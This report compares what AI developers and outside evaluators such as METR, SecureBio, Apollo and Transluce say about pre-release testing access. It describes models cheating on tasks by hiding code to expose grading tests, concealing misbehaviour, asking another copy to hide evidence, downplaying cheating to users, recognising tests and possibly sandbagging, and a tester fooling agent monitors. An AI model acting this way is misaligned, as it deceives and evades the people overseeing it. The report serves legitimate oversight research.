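Conditions can also qualify a positive result. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range without human help. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

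UK AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its two-sentence abstract that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. In the press, Constantin (2026) also mentions the missing safeguards, directly below the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and adds that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November and used a pre-release version. OpenAI later launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests. The test therefore measured what the model could do without safeguards, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to bypass them.

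Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other limits that UK AISI disclosed. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching for and responding to intruders. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection in a real company. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Someone who knew only that the models had succeeded every time could have thought they broke in from outside.

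Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and UK AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, but UK AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The running times also show how much time matters. The five hours in Constantin's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median was 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours. If an evaluator's access to GPT-6 Astra had ended after 36 hours, at least half of its successful runs would have been recorded as failures.

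The missing safeguards that qualify the Zero Energy result belong in any access statement. The absence of defenders and the setup error also qualify the result, but they fit none of the ten items because they were features of UK AISI's own test, not terms set by OpenAI. An evaluator could therefore describe its access completely and still leave them out. UK AISI plans to address the setup problem in the next version of the range by testing models from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

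## Where have system cards and evaluators' own accounts differed?

For some models, the developer and an outside evaluator have each published an account of the same testing. Readers can compare them to see whether the developer described the evaluator's work accurately. This section covers seven such pairs, all for OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote five of the evaluators' accounts and SecureBio wrote two.

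A system card and an evaluator's own account can agree, or they can differ through omission, vagueness, emphasis or contradiction. In an omission, one account leaves out a fact that would change how a reader interprets the result. A vague account fits several different facts, so the reader may assume the wrong one. When the emphasis differs, both accounts give the same facts but draw attention to different ones. Accounts contradict each other if they can't both be true. More than one of these categories can apply to the same pair of accounts. For example, a developer can give the right dates but leave out a finding.

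| Model | Evaluator | Classification | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | METR | Agreement | METR tested an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Agreement | METR got an earlier checkpoint a week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Difference of emphasis, vagueness | OpenAI gives 15 days; METR calls its time relatively short |
| GPT-5 | METR | Agreement | OpenAI's background information raised METR's confidence |
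| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Agreement on access, omissions on both sides | OpenAI leaves out that rewording could weaken refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Omission, difference of emphasis | OpenAI leaves out METR's access and explains the model's cheating differently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Agreement on access, omission | OpenAI's section on SecureBio lacks a poor result on refusals |

None of the seven contains a clear contradiction, and the way OpenAI prepares its summaries may be one reason. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compares developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The index's 2025 entry on outside testing records that, for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote its own summary of each evaluator's findings and showed it to the evaluator before release to confirm its accuracy. OpenAI had the final say on what went into the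 system card. An evaluator can therefore get a false statement corrected but can't insist that OpenAI add missing information, so omissions should be more common than contradictions.

### Versions and dates, from o1 to GPT-5

OpenAI disclosed in its o1 system card that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, and METR gave the same account. But the disclosure was easy to miss in a long document, and one commentator who discussed the card in detail assumed that METR had tested the final model. METR had to correct this publicly.

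On 27 February 2025, the day GPT-4.5 was released, METR wrote that it had received an earlier checkpoint a week before, citing OpenAI's system card. The two documents are therefore not independent accounts. But METR knew first-hand what it had received and when, so its endorsement of OpenAI's description works as a very short access statement.

OpenAI and METR gave different impressions of the same facts about the testing of o3, released that April. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work lasted 15 days. METR called its evaluation preliminary and described the testing time as relatively short. Both accounts can be true, but only METR's includes the evaluator's view that the time was limited.

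The same card is vague about which version METR had. In the introduction to the section on outside testing, OpenAI wrote that assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A few lines later, it described METR testing only "earlier checkpoints". A reader who saw only the introduction could reasonably have thought that METR tested the model customers would use.

OpenAI also never stated whether METR could see o3's reasoning, though the system card implies that it couldn't. According to the card, METR noticed nothing in the model's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there, and detecting it reliably would probably require the internal reasoning. Four months later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI stated that METR had reasoning traces for some of its assessments and that Apollo Research had rate-limited access to them.

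According to that card, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was more than two weeks and at most three. These figures are consistent but not independent, because the institute's entry links to the section of METR's report on its access to GPT-5, and OpenAI's passage summarises the same report.

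The institute's figure is also for the evaluator with the most time, and others may have had much less. In a table of SecureBio's results, OpenAI labels the ordinary version of GPT-5 "July 13" and the helpful-only version "July 26". If the labels give the dates OpenAI made these checkpoints, SecureBio had the helpful-only version for at most 12 days before GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

The index entry lists a helpful-only model as the deepest access to GPT-5 that OpenAI gave anyone. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, so it understates what METR and Apollo could see.

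METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August of that year, describes the GPT-5 evaluation briefly and does not say how long METR had access. In it, METR agrees with OpenAI that the background information was valuable. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. OpenAI says it shared all the key background information METR requested. For o3, OpenAI had shared only a subset of its internal test results.

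OpenAI's short summary is more cautious than METR's. METR says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reports the same review, of 789 runs, but adds that people who read the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach, and in one case correctly identified the exact task.

OpenAI also reported METR's criticism of the timing of its testing. METR had pointed out that the risks also arose from use inside the company, so if it had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed. The Future of Life Institute likewise records that outside testing of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment.

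### GPT-5.5 and SecureBio's wording

SecureBio's account of its access to GPT-5.5 matches OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April. Both say that SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. That period included six weekdays.

The accounts match so closely because they share much of their text. One sentence in OpenAI's card begins "Overall, we found that the checkpoint models", where "we" is evidently SecureBio. The agreement therefore shows that OpenAI passed on SecureBio's description of its access, not that the two organisations separately recorded the same dates.

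In its summary, SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5 consistently refused to give in-depth practical help with high-risk requests, but that refusals "could be weakened by varying prompt construction". The system card, which shares text with the summary, includes the point about consistent refusals and the praise for the model's scientific reasoning, but omits the sentence between them about weakening refusals.

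OpenAI's system card kept SecureBio's broader caveat that it had not systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks and was unsure whether they would stop a determined user. Readers could therefore see that the safeguards might fail, but not that SecureBio had already weakened some refusals by making a request sound harmless. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving this out. For instance, SecureBio could have added the sentence about weakened refusals after sharing its text with OpenAI.

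The card and SecureBio's own summary both omit a potentially more serious finding. The body of SecureBio's report describes cases in which GPT-5.5 refused a task and then supplied part of the answer. When asked to plan a protein-design project, the model stated a refusal in every run, but in many of those runs it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. Evaluators' own summaries can also omit important findings, and a developer that relies on the summary is likely to omit the same ones.

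OpenAI told readers more than SecureBio did on one point. According to OpenAI, the checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version. SecureBio's post calls the checkpoints "pre-release" but doesn't mention a difference. OpenAI was much better placed to know about the difference, so readers needed its account as well as SecureBio's.

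The filter setting also affected what SecureBio could conclude from BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the hazardous questions than GPT-5.4 had, but only GPT-5.4's score included the effect of its filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how the deployed model would behave. Readers who didn't know about this difference would probably have taken the lower score as evidence that the new model was less safe.

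### GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheating

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the system card and evaluators' own accounts differ most on METR's work. METR (2026) describes its access near the top of its report. It had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, and could read the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its coding harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report. The summary of METR's work in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) links to the report but includes none of these details.

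OpenAI gave more detail about other evaluators' access in the same card. It said that SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, with the biological filters off. It also warned that UK AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not that of the older models in the comparison. Since OpenAI was willing to publish this kind of detail, the gap in the passage on METR may only reflect uneven drafting.

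METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% chance of success. The model made this difficult by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

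The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. OpenAI correctly reported that the rate of cheating was unusually high and that METR didn't consider the result robust. It left out the three estimates, which is defensible because METR didn't trust any of them. But the highest is about 24 times the lowest, and seeing that range would have helped readers understand how uncertain the result was.

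The two organisations also explain the cheating differently. OpenAI suggests that it may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. METR attributes it to the model's own tendencies, possibly combined with the wording of prompts and tasks. METR also mentions that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that it tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. OpenAI's summary of METR's work leaves out the concealment, but the card covers the subject elsewhere. UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down its cheating, or failed to disclose it, when summarising its work for users.

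The summary in OpenAI's system card also omits some praise from METR, so a wish to look good doesn't fully explain what OpenAI left out. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It commended the company for monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing incidents, and not training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable. The summary also omits METR's warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model could have learned to hide them. A normal pre-release test could not settle whether it had.

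One sentence in OpenAI's summary comes close to contradicting METR. OpenAI wrote that METR had considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting" and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's stated grounds for this judgement are benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, while it used the incident reports to discuss the model's behaviour. Both documents give the same conclusion, but OpenAI's version makes METR's judgement seem to rest on more of the evidence than it did.

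SecureBio's account of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the card more closely. OpenAI reports that the railfree version scored 85% on a test of reproducing published biological AI tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives 82%, apparently for the launch candidate, which still had its refusal training. Both figures can therefore be right, but readers can tell only because the accounts identify the versions.

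OpenAI's section on SecureBio lacks one unfavourable result. SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The section may have been finished before SecureBio had this result.

The omission matters because the card includes a more favourable figure from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI found that 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses to OpenAI's most severe biological prompts were not unsafe. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the prompts differ and OpenAI's measure also credits safe answers that aren't refusals. Still, someone who saw both figures would have been less confident in the model's safeguards than someone who saw only OpenAI's figure.

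### Claude models

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model. Apollo tested the model briefly and found no significant evidence of egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. If Anthropic had written only that Apollo tested the model before release, the statement would have been true but would have given most readers the wrong impression. This case isn't one of the seven pairs because the account is Anthropic's own.

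METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage work inside the company. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Readers could therefore tell which version METR's opinion applied to, but the reviews were not evidence that METR had tested the model itself.

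METR has since evaluated a newer Claude model, Claude Opus 5.5, and lists the report, dated 22 September 2026, as "Partnership". It uses that label for work with a developer and "No company involvement" for models it tested alone, such as DeepSeek-R1. The list has 12 partnership reports, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three without company involvement. Although brief, the label keeps readers from assuming that a developer cooperated just because METR tested its model.

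According to the same page, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had left the funding question open, and readers who want to know who funds a particular evaluation have to look beyond the evaluation report.

### Testers without names

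The seven pairs exist because OpenAI named its evaluators and the evaluators published their own accounts. Many developers provide much less. The Future of Life Institute examined outside testing at eight companies, using the companies' documents and, for several of them, survey answers.

| Developer and model | Named testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and UK AISI | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only model |
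| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | No period given | Pre-release snapshots |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Black-box, safety filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | No period given | Helpful-only or base model |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None | No testing mentioned | No testing mentioned |

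The two longest periods come from Google DeepMind and xAI, the two developers that used outside testers without naming them. Both may well have given their testers plenty of time, but outsiders can't ask the testers to confirm it. An evaluator that had only a week could object to a false claim about its access, but readers wouldn't know the claim was about that evaluator, and the evaluator might not know either.

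The figure of five weeks (25 working days) for xAI also conflicts with other research. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 working days. They may have missed xAI's answer, or not counted it because no evaluator had confirmed it. Readers could have resolved the conflict if a named evaluator had published the dates of its access.

Google listed UK AISI among the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't say when the institute received the model. The statement was vague but not false, since the institute did receive the model, though only after its March release. This timing comes from Google, not the institute, and the 2025 reporting doesn't give the exact day.

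The Future of Life Institute entry is also ambiguous about what counts as deployment. It lists the period of up to five weeks as "pre-deployment" access and the version as "Preview 05-06". Google released that preview on 6 May, six weeks after the public could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was probably counting back from the full release in June. If deployment covers any publicly accessible model, as PauseAI wanted, much or all of this testing would have come after deployment.

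Google's testers also had little control over how their findings reached the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, they chose their own methods and Google DeepMind paid them for their time, but the company's internal experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports. The institute's entry describes the testers as unnamed, although it covers models released after Google had named three of them to TIME.

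METR evaluated a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it mentions in its progress report. But its list of partnerships includes no Google model, so this evaluation is not evidence that Google gave METR early access.

### Why the seven pairs can't give a rate

In the seven pairs of accounts compared here, the developer never contradicted the evaluator but omitted something important in three. These rates can't be generalised to developers as a whole, because the pairs are not a random sample. All of them concern OpenAI, and they cover only two evaluators. A pair also exists only if the evaluator was free to publish and chose to, which probably favours cases in which the two sides got on well. An evaluator whose contract forbade it to describe a bad experience would have left no document to compare.

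Even a random sample of seven pairs would be too small to show that contradictions are rare. If one in five pairs contained a contradiction, the chance of finding none in seven would be about 21% (0.8⁷). If the true rate were 35%, the chance would still be about 5%.

The counts also depend on judgement. The card for GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out METR's access, its three estimates, its praise and its warning, which could be counted as one omission or four. Several of the agreements are weak evidence of accuracy, because one side had cited or copied the other.

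Comparing documents also can't reveal what both sides left out. In November 2025 METR published a dated log of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in April 2026 SecureBio and OpenAI both gave access dates for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's report, SecureBio's summary and the system card's sections on their work all omit the dates of access. The accounts are consistent on this point, but readers can't tell from them whether either evaluator had three days or three weeks.

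## What have evaluators working inside AI companies reported about their access?

The evaluators in those seven pairs tested models from outside the company and described their access afterwards. In 2026 some evaluators also began embedded assessments, in which they work inside a developer, use some of its internal systems and may talk to its staff. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their terms at the start. These assessments come closest so far to testing access statements, because readers can compare the access a developer promised with the access the evaluators later say they received.

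The ten items suit a test of a single model, but a statement about an embedded assessment has to cover more. An evaluator inside a company may read internal documents, interview employees and study models that the company hasn't released. Readers need to know which of these the evaluator could do, and how much of its findings it was free to publish.

### METR's report on four companies

METR came close to this kind of work between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to models they used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make it hard to stop.

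Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the text. The lack of an approval right was unusual, and a month later METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol still required OpenAI's approval.

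METR disclosed that any company could have left the exercise silently at any point before approving its information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew, besides the four named. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It calls this a subjective judgement and says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

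METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its summary gives a single description of the access all four provided, so readers could not tell from it if one company had shared much less information than the others. METR thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

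METR's progress report for March to June 2026 describes how one of its researchers spent weeks working at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR says that with this access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so it concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Someone who heard only that a tester had beaten the monitors would have been much more alarmed than METR was.

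### The September pledges

Developers promised evaluators deeper access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in the model's development. Apollo added that a misaligned model might do serious damage inside a company before release, for instance by tampering with its successor, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can't examine those procedures or what the model did inside the company before release.

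In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and leaders of AI companies presented embedded evaluators as a first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman responded on 12 September with the same pledge for OpenAI. NPR quotes Altman as pledging "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

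Apollo Research welcomed the assessments, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

The phrase "employee-like" is also vague, because employees of the same company can have very different access. A researcher who trains models will usually have far more access to them than someone in sales. Outsiders can't check whether a developer has kept such a promise until someone lists the systems the evaluators can open and the people they can talk to. Over the next two months, the evaluators published some of that information.

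### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, a few weeks after the company announced that a METR team had employee-like access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August. For this work, Anthropic showed METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data.

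Both documents open by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In the assessment, METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

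These redactions matter to readers because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. If the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation, readers would have lost little by relying on METR's judgment. But another expert who could see the redacted material might interpret it differently.

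The review shows what readers can learn from an evaluator who has seen the private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stated publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two, while the private report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

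Anthropic's public sentence accurately reported its central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The private figures made Anthropic's public wording look slightly too reassuring. Anthropic had the right to redact them but evidently let METR use them. That fits Anthropic's explanation that it made redactions to keep information from competitors, though one example is weak evidence.

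Readers could also check less of the evidence from the autumn exercise than from the spring one. In the spring, METR said its report omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In October, when METR looked more closely at a single company, readers couldn't see most of the best evidence. The two exercises addressed different questions, so they can't establish a trend. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply to much of what only employees see. Deeper access may therefore improve the evaluator's judgement while making the public more dependent on the evaluator's word.

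### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each would receive what its assessment needed from the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

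Apollo Research's terms appear in its 2026 publication *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* and in the company statements that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, three days before OpenAI's announcement.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | No number given; OpenAI must approve them |
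| Question | Do models try to subvert their developer's control, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
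| Redaction | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Explaining the limits | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Both evaluators have far more time than outside testers usually get before a release. Even the shorter pilot spans about 30 weekdays, though some fall over Christmas and New Year.

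METR's agreement covers a narrower subject. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did in training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitoring picked up. It chooses its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

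Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will examine the models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The same post relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Readers judging Goodfire's findings would want to know this, but an access statement that covered only models and dates would omit it.

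The agreements differ most from earlier ones in what the evaluators can say about their own position. Apollo Research has an agreed right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot. The rights protect statements about the work, but the findings and evidence can still be redacted. For example, Apollo might have to remove a training record from its report, but it could still tell readers that the removal had weakened the case for one of its conclusions.

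The terms quoted by Mowshowitz include a separate rule for conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This goes further than SecureBio's policy on refused requests. Transluce will also document its conditions using AEF-1. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

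The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests partly on the danger from such models. Under the ban, Transluce's public report could describe its access completely and still omit its most worrying result. OpenAI's leadership could not keep such a result to itself, because Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee.

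### Did the agreements meet the pledge?

Before its pilot with OpenAI began, Transluce wrote that the arrangement would give it internal information that outside evaluators hadn't generally had, but was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce hoped for a larger agreement with OpenAI in early 2027, so it had an obvious reason to be polite, which makes the remark more credible.

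Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same point to NPR in more detail. Only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

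OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Ahmad's description and Transluce's can both be true, since access can be deep in some areas and still fall well short of an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a "White House Accord" and didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. On that reading, Transluce's statement is consistent with the November announcement but shows that the September pledge was still unmet, at least for Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim about the accord is plausible, welcomes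 the choice of evaluators, and hopes the pilot will lead to what Altman promised.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

By 4 December, 18 days after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

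The narrower scope would remove most of what Apollo had set out to do. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it had listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
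- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

The pilot covers versions of all four. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could examine some of the evidence for the first claim, but only for that model. It would learn little about the third claim, which depends on records of how the company's staff and systems used its models. Six people working for four months can't make up for not being allowed to see those records.

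The two accounts might be compatible. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to begin with one part of training and widen Apollo's access later. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages, and Apollo planned one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. Meinke, however, was describing the full scope as OpenAI interpreted it. If Meinke understood OpenAI correctly, the second stage would not have widened Apollo's access.

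The published terms favour Apollo on one point. For the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, along with monitoring systems and the behaviours those systems had flagged. It is hard to see how one part of one model's training could satisfy that. But "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, which could in principle supply several models for comparison while limiting the assessment to one. The contract may define the scope more precisely, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes it.

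Apollo objects that the scope shrank after it had agreed to a larger one. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. A narrow scope isn't a breach in itself. METR's first assessment at OpenAI also concerns a single training run, but OpenAI said so at the start, so readers can take that into account when they judge METR's eventual findings.

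In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale sided with Apollo. It judged that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, that the announcement itself fell short of Altman's pledge, and that Apollo could not assess its claims with that access. The memo is useful as an expert opinion on what access is needed to assess the claims. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI offered, because Nightingale isn't one of the four evaluators and its founder had criticised the programme from the start.

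Both parties also have something to gain. Apollo wants more access, and public pressure might help it in the negotiations, as Chen implied. OpenAI has argued that hosting outside evaluators is a better way to keep AI safe than publicly led oversight, and that argument is weaker if one of those evaluators says it can't do its job. These motives don't show that either account is false.

Still, the public learned about the disagreement quickly. Under an ordinary confidential contract, Apollo might have had to finish the four months and then negotiate over every sentence about its access. In this case, Apollo had published its plans and secured the right to discuss its limits, and OpenAI had published a list of what it would provide. Meinke's one sentence therefore let outsiders see that something might have gone wrong and identify which promises to check. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen objected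 to the statement's accuracy and timing, but not to Apollo's right to make it.

Meinke's and Chen's statements weren't enough to establish who was right. Meinke's was short, Chen's didn't specify what access OpenAI had intended, and nobody else who had seen the negotiations had given a public account. A dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers, like the one Transluce has promised for its own pilot, would settle much more, as would the passage of the agreement that defines the scope. On 5 December, Faisal reported that the talks were still going on.

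## Are evaluators free to say what access they had?

Apollo could complain publicly about its access because its agreement with OpenAI let it discuss the limits of its work. Most evaluators have had no such right. Their contracts are usually confidential, so they can describe their access only as far as the contract or the developer allows.

A contract can restrict what an evaluator says about its access. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the evaluator from revealing what it learned in confidence, which may include the dates, the checkpoints and the fact that it had access. A right of advance review lets the developer read a report and comment on it, but the evaluator can ignore the comments. A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular information, and a right of approval lets the developer delay publication until it accepts the text. Some contracts, such as Transluce's,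 also limit what an evaluator can publish about unreleased models.

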